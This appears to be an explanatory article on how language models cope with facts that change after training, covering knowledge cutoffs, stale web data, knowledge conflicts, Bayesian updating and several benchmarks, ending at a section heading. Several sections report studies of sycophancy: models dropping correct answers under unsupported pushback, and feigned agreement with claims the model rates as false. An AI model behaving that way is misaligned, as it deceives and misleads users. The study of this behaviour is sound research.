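# How language models handle facts that change: outdated knowledge, new evidence and sycophancy

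## How a model's knowledge goes out of date

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it, mostly web pages, books and code. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and these stay fixed until the developer trains the model again. A model's parametric knowledge, or memory, is what it can state from its weights alone, without being given any documents. The training text stops at some date, but companies keep replacing their chief executives and governments keep amending their rules. As a result, some of the model's answers become outdated, meaning that they were once correct but no longer are.

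Suppose A ran a company for ten years, and B took over some months after a model's training text ended. If a user asks the model who runs the company, it will name A, because nothing in its weights marks A as a former head. The answer is wrong, even though it matches everything in the training text.

Developers could in principle keep training a model on fresh text, but they seldom do so between releases. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *LLMLagBench*: further training is impractical for very large models, and it can damage a model's existing knowledge, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. So news of a change usually has to reach the model through its context, which is all the text available to it when it answers: the service operator's instructions, the conversation so far, attached documents and tool output.

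B's name can enter the context in several ways. The user may paste in the press release, may have mentioned B in passing twenty messages earlier, or may just write "No, it's B now" and offer nothing else. A search may also turn up this week's article about B, quite possibly alongside five older ones about A. Fetching documents, usually by search, and placing them in the context before the model answers is called retrieval. If the model changes its answer after seeing B's name, this is called in-context updating. It doesn't change the weights, so in a new conversation without that information, the same model will name A again.

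Retrieval also requires something to prompt a search. Pęzik and colleagues warn that a model with access to search may not recognise that a question is time-sensitive. For example, "Who runs the company?" contains no date or hint that the answer may have changed.

### What a cutoff date means

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or no text. Developers publish it, usually as a single month. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a cutoff of April 30, 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives June 2026 for a model released that September, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same month for the newer Claude Fable 5.2. Older models can stay available with earlier cutoffs. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists training data through August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and through July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

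A model's knowledge may not end cleanly at its stated cutoff month. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives March 2026 as the cutoff but adds that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, fourteen months earlier. If an office changed hands during that gap, a reader couldn't tell from the card which officeholder the model would name. Anthropic distinguishes the training data cutoff, where the text ends, from the reliable knowledge cutoff, the date up to which it considers the model's knowledge dependable. The two dates are the same for Claude Fable 5.1, but they can differ.

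A model may give an outdated answer even when a fact changed before its training cutoff, partly because little has been written about recent events. Suppose B is appointed to replace A in a post. A few news reports appear that day, but the interviews, profiles, court filings and encyclopedia edits that mention B accumulate over the following years. If a model's training text ends one month after the appointment, it includes those few reports about B and ten years of text about A. Asked who holds the post, the model may well answer A.

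Training makes the problem of outdated knowledge worse because it generally ignores when a text was written. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a basketball player whom some articles place at one club and some at another. Without dates to separate the articles, the model in effect averages over them and has low confidence in any of the correct answers. The paper also reports that a model without date information often favoured the name that was most prominent over the whole training period.

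The other reason is that a new copy of the web is full of old pages. The main evidence comes from Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*. They distinguished the cutoff that a developer reports from the effective cutoff, which is the date of the version of a resource that best matches a model's knowledge. To measure the effective cutoff for Wikipedia, they took about 5,000 of the most heavily edited articles, collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, and computed each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each successive token (a word or a piece of one), so a low value means that the model predicted the text well. A model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is the month with the lowest perplexity, averaged over all the articles.

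For RedPajamas, a family of models with openly documented training data, that month was in mid-2019, although the data included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

Because the training text was public, Cheng and colleagues could search it for the cause. They looked for text that closely resembled their Wikipedia articles and matched each find to the nearest monthly version. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the RedPajamas data were versions from before 2023. Most had come from Common Crawl, a public archive that copies large parts of the web at intervals and supplies much of the training text for language models. Other sites republish encyclopedia articles and never update them, so a 2023 crawl can pick up text from 2016. Developers' software for removing duplicates missed many of these copies because it doesn't treat versions that differ by a few edits as identical.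 One dataset even kept two passages that differed only in spacing. Another excluded all of wikipedia.org but still contained Wikipedia text from other sites.

A comparison within the study supports this explanation more strongly than a correlation would. Models trained on the Pile, an earlier dataset with relatively little crawled text, had an effective cutoff of March 2020, exactly the date of the dataset's Wikipedia copy. The Pile's makers had deliberately included that copy three times. For models trained on a version of the Pile without the extra copies, the sharp match disappeared and the effective cutoff was earlier. The effective cutoff seems to depend much more on how often each version of a page occurs than on the date of the newest version.

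For New York Times articles, by contrast, the effective cutoffs of the models that Cheng and colleagues could test matched the end of the crawled data. A newspaper article from 2018 remains a 2018 article, whereas an encyclopedia page about a company is edited when the company gets a new head. The lag is therefore worst for pages that state who currently holds a post.

Dhingra and colleagues had expected something closer to the opposite. They wrote that crawls contain more new documents than old ones, and worried that models would forget the distant past. Both can be true, since the web may hold more pages from recent years overall but mostly old versions of any long-standing page. For a question like who runs a company, the count by Cheng and colleagues in *Dated Data* is more relevant, and it is a count of actual training text. However, it covers an earlier generation of models, and developers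 may have improved their filtering since. Outsiders can't repeat the count where the training text is secret, and even the perplexity measurement requires access to a model's probabilities. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) extended that measurement to five more models. It also put 18 questions about recurring events to two small open models, and the recency of their answers did not point clearly to any one year.

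A cruder method for closed models is to ask about dated events and see where the correct answers stop. Pęzik and colleagues had a language model draft about 8,400 such questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025, checked the drafts by hand and kept 1,713. They then used a statistical procedure to find when a model's score dropped abruptly. For Claude Sonnet 4, which has a declared cutoff of January 2025, they found the expected collapse in December 2024 and an earlier drop in February 2023, from an average of 1.25 to 0.93 on a scale that ends at 2. They suggest that the model's main training data may have ended around February 2023, with a smaller amount of later text added afterwards. This is a guess, because the share of questions that the model declined to answer rose at the same point, from 29% to 47%. Some of the drop may therefore reflect a trained reluctance to talk about recent events,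 and thin coverage would also produce a decline.

Models can be wrong about their own cutoff dates. When asked in tests, Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year earlier than both the developer's stated cutoff and the date after which its answers became less accurate. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave September 2021, two years before its accuracy dropped.

A model's knowledge may also extend up to a few months past its stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that this date may cover only the main body of training text, while the human feedback that developers collect later contains some information about subsequent events.

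A model can still give the old answer after learning about a change. *ViAdminShift* (2026) looks at Vietnam's administrative reform of 2025, which merged many provinces and local units. Most of the models that knew about the reform still used the old divisions when the question didn't mention it, but gave the new names when it did. The study did not examine training data, but suggests that a lagging effective cutoff and the abundance of older text may be causes. In the company example, the same model would answer "Who runs it?" with A and "Who succeeded A?" with B.

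### Facts that can change, and sources that disagree

A mutable fact, such as who runs a company, can be expected to change, while a stable fact, such as the city where someone was born, cannot. Whether a fact is mutable depends on what kind of fact it is, not on whether it has changed recently. Who runs a company is mutable even if the same person has run it for thirty years, because somebody else will take over. In *When Facts Change*, Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) criticise an earlier dataset for classifying an athlete's club as stable information if the athlete had stayed there for three years.

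When two of the sources that a model could answer from contradict each other, the result is a knowledge conflict. Wallat and colleagues follow the usual division into three kinds, which the company illustrates easily enough:

- In a context–memory conflict, the model's weights favour A and a document in its context names B.
- In an inter-context conflict, two texts in the context disagree. A search returns one article naming A and another naming B, or the user wrote "A" on Monday and "B" on Thursday in the same long conversation.
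- In an intra-memory conflict, the contradiction lies within the weights. The model learned both names and produces one or the other depending on the wording, much as with the Vietnamese provinces.

Knowing whether a fact can change helps a model resolve some of these conflicts. If a recent document names B, a model has good reason to prefer it, because the company may have replaced its head after the cutoff. If a document instead gives a different city as A's birthplace, one of the sources must be wrong, because a person's birthplace doesn't change. But this knowledge doesn't protect a model against false reports of a change. Suppose a document announces that the new head is C, a person who has never worked there. As Wallat and colleagues point out about cases of this kind, a model cannot reject the claim on the grounds that such facts don't change, and has to rely instead on who published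 the document, when they published it, and whether anything else supports it.

### Two opposite failures

A model can make two opposite mistakes about who runs the company. It can reject good evidence. When the user supplies a dated press release about B's appointment, the model still answers A, or treats the release as a mistake because it contradicts what the model learned. The model can also accept a name without evidence. When the user writes "I'm pretty sure it's C", without giving a source or reason, the model apologises and agrees.

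The second failure is a case of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to fit its answers to what the user seems to believe or want to hear, at the expense of accuracy. Two forms matter for changing facts. Factual sycophancy means endorsing a false claim that the model would otherwise reject, because the user appears to believe it. For example, the model might agree that C is the head of the company because the user opened the conversation by saying so. Unsupported yielding means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees without giving any new information, such as by replying "Are you sure? I don't think so."

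The first systematic studies of sycophancy came from researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators. Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, gave models short biographies of invented users that made their opinions evident, then asked questions on which those users would have a view. Larger models more often gave the answer the user would have liked. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that five AI assistants also deferred to users on factual questions, and proposed human ratings as a cause. Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant by having people compare pairs of answers, then training the model towards the kind that people prefer. In a set of such comparisons, Sharma and colleagues found that agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best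 predictors of which answer had won. Raters value accuracy as well, but if they also reward agreement, even unintentionally, training makes the model more likely to agree. This is probably a large part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because Perez and colleagues had found the same tendency in models that had not yet been trained on human ratings.

A model that accepts unsupported corrections and a model that rejects well-supported ones can both appear to behave well if one looks only at the final answer. If the correct answer has changed from A to B, and a user writes "It's B now" with no source, a model that switches to B is correct. But if it would have switched just as readily to C, it was correct only because the user happened to be. Likewise, a model that refuses to accept C may have weighed the claim and found no support for it, or it may be one that would also have refused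 B when shown a press release confirming it.

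## When a model should change its answer

Whether a model was right to change its answer depends on the support for the change when it answered, not on whether the new answer later proves correct. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue for this standard, which they call *ex ante* ("from beforehand"). A model can follow good evidence to a wrong answer, or accept an unsupported claim that happens to be true. They write that judging by the outcome would "hold the model accountable for information it could not have used".

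Suppose a user pastes in a press release announcing that B now runs the company. The release is dated and names a press officer, but it is forged and A is still in charge. A model that switches its answer to B is wrong, though the evidence justified the switch. If the user offers no evidence and just says "It's B now", a model that agrees may be right only because the user happened to be.

Accuracy matters over many cases because a model that follows the evidence should be right more often than one that always yields when challenged or one that never does. A single answer can't distinguish these models, so a fair test has to keep the claim fixed and vary the support for it.

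The standard is hard to apply because somebody has to judge how strong the support was. Shapira and colleagues offer no general rule, but they treat it as settled that a model should reject a plainly false claim from a user and accept a reliable correction. In the cases between these, they argue, how much weight a user's confidence or claimed expertise deserves depends on the stakes and on the role people want the system to play. Bayes' rule, the formula for changing a probability in light of evidence, would give the exact size of the change, but one rarely knows the right numbers in a conversation. Working through a case with made-up numbers is still useful, but the numbers depend on whether the facts may have changed since the model learned them.

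### Correcting an error and catching up with a change

Logicians have studied rational belief change as a subject of its own since the 1980s. The dominant theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, *K*, that contains all its logical consequences. To revise *K* by a new sentence *p*, the agent first removes "not *p*", along with enough other sentences that "not *p*" no longer follows from the rest, and then adds *p*. In symbols, K \* p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p, where ÷ stands for removal.

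AGM also has a rule for revision called Success, which requires that the agent always end up believing the new sentence. A language model that obeyed Success for every sentence a user typed would be completely sycophantic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Success the most controversial of the basic rules for revision and describes several theories that drop it. In credibility-limited revision, the agent accepts a sentence only if it belongs to a set of credible ones, and otherwise changes nothing. In screened revision, some core beliefs are immune, and the agent rejects whatever contradicts them. If "A runs the company" were one of those core beliefs, the model would stubbornly dismiss a genuine press release that contradicted it. The logic therefore allows both sycophancy and stubbornness, and it doesn't determine which sentences are credible.

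Katsuno and Mendelzon (1991), in *On the Difference between Updating a Knowledge Base and Revising It*, argued that the AGM rules fit *revision*, which takes in new information about a world that has stayed the same, but not *update*, which changes beliefs because the world has changed. Update needs substantially different rules. Most changes to databases are updates, such as "increase Joe's salary by 5%", an example from the 1992 version of their paper. Database researchers had worked on update before them, but the survey *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) credits Katsuno and Mendelzon with clarifying the distinction.

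In a standard example, an agent knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If somebody reports that there is a book, the agent should conclude that there is no magazine, which is a revision. If somebody reports having just put a book there, the agent should also believe that there is a book, but it should conclude nothing about the magazine, which may still be there.

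Suppose a model's weights support the statements that A runs a company and that A signed its 2024 accounts as chief executive. If B took over this spring, the second statement is still true. If the model had mixed up two companies and B was in charge all along, the second statement is probably false too. A model that treats a succession as an error might apologise for its mistake and then name B as the signatory of the 2024 accounts. A test that covered only the current chief executive would miss this.

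Adding dates to statements removes much of the difficulty. Friedman and Halpern (1999), in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, pointed out that revision requires only that the truth of statements stays fixed, even if the world changes. If "A ran the company in June 2026" is true, it stays true after A leaves, while "A runs the company" becomes false. They showed that when every statement is replaced with a set of dated versions, update in Katsuno and Mendelzon's sense comes very close to AGM revision. Both then amount to conditioning, which means ruling out the possibilities that conflict with the new information and keeping the relative plausibility of the rest. Revision starts from full confidence that nothing changes over time, while update allows for change and explains a surprising observation by a recent event. Bayes' rule also works on statements with a fixed truth value,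 so it can handle a change of chief executive as long as the statements have dates.

The evidence alone may not be enough to tell whether a fact has changed or the earlier belief was wrong. *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* gives the example of a reasoner who believes that a bird called Tweety has a broken wing and then gets evidence to the contrary. The wing may have healed, or it may never have been broken. A model that reads "It's B now" is in a similar position, and has to rely on how likely each explanation was beforehand.

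### How far one statement should move a model

All the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that heads of companies stay for seven years on average, that they are equally likely to leave at any time, and that a user is writing 18 months after the model's cutoff. The chance that A has left in the meantime is

1 − exp(−1.5 / 7) ≈ 19%.

This is the *prior*, the probability before the user says anything. A real estimate would allow for A's age and any announced retirement, but 19% is good enough for this example.

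Now the user writes that B runs the company. The strength of this evidence is its *likelihood ratio*: how much more often users would write such a thing if there had been a change than if there hadn't. Say that 10% of users in this kind of conversation would name a new head after a change, and that 0.5% would do so by mistake without one. The ratio is then 20. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

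odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds that A has gone are 0.19 / 0.81, or about 0.24. Multiplying by 20 gives about 4.8, or a probability of 83%. The model should therefore lean towards thinking that A has gone, even though the user has offered no source.

For a stable fact such as a birthplace, the only question is whether the model has it wrong, and for a well-documented person the chance of that might be 1%. If the user names another city with the same confidence, and the ratio is again 20, the probability that the model is wrong rises only to about 17%. It should keep its answer. These results can be set beside weaker and stronger kinds of evidence:

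| What the user provides | Likelihood ratio | Chance that A has left | Chance that the birthplace is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | about 1 | 19% | 1% |
| A hesitant guess | 3 | 42% | 3% |
| A plain statement | 20 | 83% | 17% |
| An official document | 1,000 | over 99% | 91% |

"Are you sure?" has a likelihood ratio near 1 because users ask it about right and wrong answers alike. The question may be a good reason for a model to check its answer, but shouldn't by itself change that answer, even if the user asks five times. Repeating a claim also adds almost no evidence beyond the first statement, so a model that multiplied the odds by 20 each time would be counting the same evidence repeatedly.

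Agreeing with a user is therefore not always sycophancy. It can be the correct response to weak evidence about something that was quite likely to have changed anyway. If C is as plausible a successor as B, and the model knows nothing about either appointment, the same plain statement about C should move the model about as far as one about B. Accepting C may look bad at first, but it doesn't prove sycophancy. Better evidence of sycophancy would be the model accepting a new birthplace just as readily, or dropping A when the user merely asks whether it is sure.

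The probability that A has left is 83%. The probability that B is the successor is somewhat lower, since a user can be right about the departure and wrong about the name. The model may also have been wrong about A from the start. If the chance of that is 1%, as for the birthplace, a change is about 19 times as likely as an error. The statement about B supports both explanations roughly equally, so it leaves this ratio about the same. The model should therefore assume that A has been replaced and keep what it knows about earlier years.

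The time since the cutoff matters as much as the user's words. The same statement about B would raise the probability of a change to only 19% one month after the cutoff, but to 95% after five years. After about four years and ten months, the model should treat its answer as doubtful even without the user's statement, because the chance that A has left passes one half. To take this into account, a model needs today's date in its context and a realistic estimate of when its knowledge ends. If that knowledge ended fourteen months before the stated cutoff, which Google DeepMind considers possible in some domains for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the prior probability of a change, before the user's statement, would rise from 19% to 32%.

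The likelihood ratio is the weakest part of the calculation. Nobody has a reliable count of how often users are right when they correct a model about a chief executive, and the figure surely varies between a finance journalist and someone who half remembers a headline. But with any ratio from 5 to 90, the model should conclude that A has probably left but still trust its memory of the birthplace.

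### What an honest answer includes

If a model without search is 83% sure that A still runs the company, it can answer "A ran the company as of June 2026." Its training data can support that claim, which remains true after A leaves. "A runs the company" is a claim about today, and the model has no information about today. With the date, the user also knows what to check. A fact that doesn't change, such as a birthplace, doesn't need a date.

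The wording of the answer should also match the probability. A model is *calibrated* if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at other levels of confidence. At 83%, something like "B has probably taken over since my information ends" is accurate, and a flat "Yes, B runs the company" is too confident. If the model can search, it should usually do so before it answers, particularly when a mistake would have serious consequences. For example, an 83% chance of being right is too low for a user who is addressing a legal notice to the head of a company.

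When a model changes its answer, it should explain why. If it replies, "You say that B has taken over, which would be after my training data ends, so I'll go by that," the user can see that the new answer relies on what they said. If it replies, "You're right, I apologise for the error," the user may think the model has confirmed the news from an independent source. That reply also describes a change in the world as a mistake.

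The worst case is feigned persuasion. If the model still gives its original answer an 83% probability but tells the user with the wrong birthplace "You're absolutely right", it asserts something it rates as probably false. As Shapira and colleagues note, a model's agreement doesn't imply that it now judges the user's answer correct. Because nobody can directly observe what a model "thinks", they tested whether its answers differed when the user would see them and when only a grader would.

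A model can disagree with a user and still be helpful. It can draft the letter to B as the user asked and mention in one line that its own information names A. It can also leave a disagreement about a birthplace unresolved and suggest a source that would settle it.

### How closely models follow Bayes' rule

Two studies from 2026 measure how much models change their answers in response to evidence, in settings controlled enough to determine how much they should have changed them. In both studies, the hidden fact stays fixed throughout each trial, so neither tests how models handle facts that change over time. If every toss comes from the same coin, for example, the first toss is as informative as the hundredth. If somebody could swap the coin halfway through, a good reasoner would give the older tosses less weight.

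In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open models a series of 100 coin tosses, one at a time, and had them predict the next toss after each. The coin came up heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. They used the probability that a model assigned to the answer "heads" as its estimate, and swapped the answer letters to cancel any preference for "A" or "B". If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads on the next toss, after *t* tosses with *h* heads, is (h + 1) / (t + 2). Seven heads in ten tosses give 8/12, or 67%.

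The models generally moved their estimates in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100%. The error also depended on how many tosses each message contained, although it shouldn't have. For the smallest Qwen model, the average error was about 26 percentage points with one toss per message and 15 with ten.

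A second task required the models to use what they had inferred. They received 50 ratings by an unknown user, with the film titles replaced by labels, and had to work out which of four types of viewer the user was and predict the user's rating for another film. Samanta and colleagues scored each answer by its distance from the Bayesian one, from 0 for a perfect match to 100. From the smallest Llama model to the largest, the distance fell from 61 to 45 for the type of viewer but rose from 28 to 53 for the rating. The models were at a slight disadvantage because they received only average ratings for each type, while the Bayesian calculation used the full distributions, but that can't easily explain why one score improved and the other got worse. Models can apparently infer something and fail to use it, much like those that had learned about Vietnam's administrative reform but kept using the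 old province names.

Samanta and colleagues found that conversation also biases models. They used 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Models either read the facts passively or discussed them with a simulated poster. In discussion, they gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault, especially early on, when they had little evidence. The larger models corrected much of this bias as they received more facts, but the smaller ones mostly didn't. Because a quarrel has no exact Bayesian answer, Samanta and colleagues compared the models' judgments with the forum's verdict.

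The seven models belong to the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and have at most 70 billion parameters, so they are well behind the best current models. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. The researchers built a set of 96,000 biological hypotheses, half of them true. One might state that a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells. A model first estimated the probability that a hypothesis was true before seeing any experimental results. It then saw up to 16 related results, one at a time, and gave a new probability after each.

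They measured the movement in decibans. A deciban is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the odds change, so 10 decibans multiply the odds by ten and 3 decibans roughly double them. The user's statement about B had a ratio of 20, which is about 13 decibans. The unit is convenient because adding decibans is equivalent to multiplying ratios, and because it measures the effect of the evidence separately from the starting probability.

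After all 16 results, Claude Opus 5 had moved least, by an average of 1.39 decibans towards the truth, enough to take a probability from 50% to 58%. The most responsive model, Qwen3 answering without written reasoning, moved 4.37 decibans, enough to go from 50% to 73%. These averages alone don't show that Claude Opus 5 is stubborn or that Qwen3 reasons better, because Qwen3 in this mode also had the worst forecasts of any model tested. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, was 0.33, against 0.28 for Claude Opus 5. Lower is better, and both did worse than always saying 50%, which scores 0.25. Claude Opus 5 tended to rank true hypotheses above false ones, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

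A model can move little overall and still overreact to each piece of evidence, because steps in opposite directions partly cancel out. Igoe and colleagues therefore checked the individual steps. If a result raises a model's odds by 5 decibans, hypotheses should turn out true correspondingly more often after such steps than after steps near zero. Every model's steps were too large. For Qwen3 without reasoning, they were about eight times larger than the outcomes justified, while the frontier models overreacted less. Each stated probability was a single random sample, and this noise accounts for part of the apparent overreaction. But a version of Qwen3 that the researchers had trained to output a probability directly, with no sampling, also overreacted, so noise can't explain all of it.

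Training helped considerably. Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3 with a scoring rule under which a model does best, on average, by stating the probability it actually holds. One of the resulting models changed its probabilities by nearly the right amount, and its Brier score fell to 0.19. They also trained versions on two of the three areas of biology in the collection and tested them on the third. Most of the improvement in calibration carried over, but the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones did not. Calibration may have carried over partly because exactly half the hypotheses were true in every area. With facts that change, the right starting probability is 19% for one question and 1% for another, so a model has to know which kind of question it is answering.

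## Testing which version of a fact a model recalls on its own

A model that names A as head of the company may never have learned about B, or it may have learned about both and still be more likely to answer A. In the first case, B's name has to come from outside the model. In the second, a better-worded question might be enough to get the model to name B.

To find out whether a model that gives an outdated answer also knows the newer one, researchers test its parametric knowledge alone. They choose a fact that changed on a known date, preferably well before the model's cutoff, and ask about it twice. The first question has no date ("Who runs the company?"), and the second has a date after the change ("As of June 2024, who ran the company?"). A model that gives the old answer and then the new one knows the newer fact but doesn't use it by default. If it gives the old answer both times, the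 newer fact may be missing from its weights, or the date may have been too weak a hint. The test can't distinguish these explanations.

If the model answers in its own words, a person or a second model has to sort the answers into current, outdated and otherwise wrong. Comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to two names, "A" and "B", avoids this work, but it forces a choice between them even if the model would have given neither. Researchers also need to test facts that haven't changed, because otherwise a low score may only mean that the model knows little about the subject.

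### Early tests with dated questions

In 2021, Dhingra and colleagues built TempLAMA, an early dataset of this kind. Its 50,310 fill-in-the-blank queries come from the public database Wikidata and cover nine kinds of fact, such as the team an athlete plays for. Each query belongs to a year from 2010 to 2020, so "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ..." has the answer Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019. Compared with models trained on a single year of news, a model trained on news articles without their dates did worst on facts that had held for less than five years. Adding the year to each training article raised the overall score for 2010 to 2018 only slightly, from 28.1 to 29.6 out of 100.

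In *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models*, Wallat, Jatowt and Anand (2024) turned these queries into ordinary questions that named the year. Accuracy rose with the year named, peaked at 2015 or 2017 depending on the model, and then fell, although the training data ran to 2021 or beyond. They called the failure to follow a recent change *temporal inertia*. Asked which team Tom Brady played for in 2020, the model Alpaca named the New England Patriots, whom he had just left. They estimated that such errors affected 9% to 19% of cases in three models. For between 21% and 67% of the facts, the same models gave one answer whatever year the question named. Naming a year in the question is therefore an unreliable way to get the answer for that year, at least with models of that generation.

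The form of the question also matters. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2024) found in *ChroKnowledge* that models did worse on recent years when they had to produce an answer, but the drop was much smaller when they could choose from four options or judge a statement true or false. Either the models knew more than they produced, or the options made the questions easier.

### evolveQA: changing facts in technical and health documents

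Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) examined this gap in *When Facts Change: Probing LLMs on Evolving Knowledge with evolveQA*, using a dataset called evolveQA. They objected that earlier tests relied on famous people and teams, which models memorise easily, and did not account for models' different knowledge cutoffs. Their questions come from three collections of dated documents: announcements about Amazon's cloud service AWS, announcements about Microsoft's equivalent, Azure, and World Health Organization (WHO) reports of disease outbreaks.

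A language model grouped passages from different dates that described the same detail, such as the number of days of data that a service keeps. It then wrote a question about the detail and extracted an answer from each relevant document. For each model under test, the researchers discarded documents published after its cutoff and took the latest remaining information as correct, so the correct answer to a question could differ between models. They dropped any question whose answer hadn't changed by the cutoff. This left 717 questions for the model with the earliest cutoff, August 2023, and 922 for those with the latest, August 2024.

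They tested twelve models, from Claude 3 Haiku and the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5-mini and Llama 4 Maverick. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, sorted the open answers into current, outdated and incorrect. A separate set of about 1,200 questions covered facts from the same three collections that hadn't changed. The averages over the twelve models are:

| Source | Unchanging facts, open question | Changing facts, open question | Outdated answers to those questions | Changing facts, multiple choice |
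|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 37% | 21% | 48% | 63% |
| Azure | 35% | 22% | 43% | 69% |
| WHO | 59% | 35% | 36% | 70% |

Individual models scored between 12% and 51% on open questions about changing facts, and between 53% and 76% when they could choose from a list. Nakshatri and colleagues report that models scored 6 to 31 percentage points lower on changing facts than on unchanging ones. That range excludes two small models that did about equally badly on changing and unchanging facts about Azure, since a model that knows little about a field will do badly whether or not the facts change. Gemma 3 4B scored less than one point lower on the changing facts, and Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly higher on them.

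The high share of outdated answers is probably the most useful result. GPT-5-mini, the best model on the AWS questions, gave the current answer 30% of the time, an outdated one 43% of the time and a wrong one 27% of the time. Models that didn't know the facts at all would probably have given more answers that had never been true. The result doesn't seem to depend much on which model judged the answers. In a human check of 100 questions, Claude Sonnet 4 sorted about 96% of the answers correctly, and the general pattern was the same when GPT-4.1-mini judged the Claude models. However, only 80% of the questions passed all of the human quality checks.

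Nakshatri and colleagues then checked which option models chose on questions they had given outdated answers to in the open format. The models picked the current answer in 32% of cases for the WHO reports, 41% for Azure and 45% for AWS. The paper doesn't clearly state what these are percentages of, but it almost certainly means the outdated answers. If the 45% were of all AWS questions, the models would have chosen correctly after more than nine in ten outdated answers, which is implausible because they chose correctly on only 63% of AWS questions overall.

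They conclude that the newer fact is often in the model's memory even when the model gives the older one in a free answer. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a model that knows nothing would still pick the right answer from four options a quarter of the time. A simple correction for guessing would reduce 32% to about 10%, and 45% to about 27%. The correction is rough, since a model that has just given the old answer may tend to choose it again when it appears among the options, and would then guess right less often.

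A model can also guess well without knowing the fact. In one example, the number of AWS regions that offer a search service goes from four to five to seven. Anyone who assumes that cloud services grow would pick the highest number.

The choice became harder when the wrong options included an answer that used to be correct, and GPT-4.1-mini's score on the AWS questions fell from 63% to 48%. These questions are closer to asking who runs a company, because the new answer replaces the old one. The full dataset also includes questions for which later documents only add valid answers, such as the several ways the search service can obtain information about its users.

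Adding a "current date" to the open question generally made little difference. Adding a description of the topic helped more, by up to 11 points, perhaps because it showed the model which detail the question was about.

### Known but not preferred: a stricter definition

A right choice among options can't show that a model would ever produce the newer answer itself. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, used a stricter test, in which the only help is a date. They call the failure *parametric temporal conflict*, a special case of the intra-memory conflict described earlier. If *q* is the undated question and *c* is the date, a model has such a conflict when

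P(old | q) > P(new | q), and

P(new | q, c) ≫ P(old | q, c).

The model assigns the old name a higher probability than the new one when no date is given, but adding a date reverses the order. The sign ≫ means "much greater than", but the count includes reversals of any size.

A reversal may mean little if the model assigns both names a very low probability. Hossain and colleagues therefore added a recovery filter. They keep a case only if the model, when given the date, assigns the new name an average log-probability of at least −3 per token (a probability of roughly 5%). This is fairly lenient, because the rest of a name may be easy to predict from its first part, which raises the average.

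The test used 8,746 handovers between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, covering heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. The predecessor had to have served for at least 180 days, and the successor had to start within 60 days of the predecessor's end date. Four open models with at most 8 billion parameters were tested: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. All were base models, which are trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants.

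Without a date, the four models preferred the older name in 53% to 54% of all cases. Among the cases that passed the filter, only 4% to 10% were conflicts. The published rates also make it possible to work out something that Hossain and colleagues don't discuss, which is how often the date made matters worse by moving a model from the new name to the old one:

| Model | Old name preferred without a date | Date moves the model from old to new | Date moves the model from new to old | Cases passing the filter | Conflicts among those |
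|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 53.0% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 28.2% | 4.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.4% | 3.6% | 1.6% | 39.8% | 7.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% | 64.6% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.0% | 7.3% | 2.8% | 66.1% | 10.3% |

Any change of wording will reverse some answers where the model only slightly prefers one version. In the smallest model, adding the date shifted almost as many cases toward the wrong answer as toward the right one, so many of that model's apparent conflicts could be noise. In Llama, the date helped more than twice as often as it harmed, but the net benefit over all cases was only 4.5 percentage points. This fits evolveQA's finding that a date alone rarely helps much.

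The overlap between models is better evidence that the conflicts aren't random. Mistral and Llama share 193 conflicts, about five times as many as two random sets of the same sizes would. The two Qwen models share only 38, but they have fewer conflicts to begin with, and 38 is also about five times the number expected by chance. The difference between the pairs is therefore weak evidence for Hossain and colleagues' suggestion that training on data from a similar period affects overlap more than belonging to the same family.

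### How many outdated answers hide a newer fact

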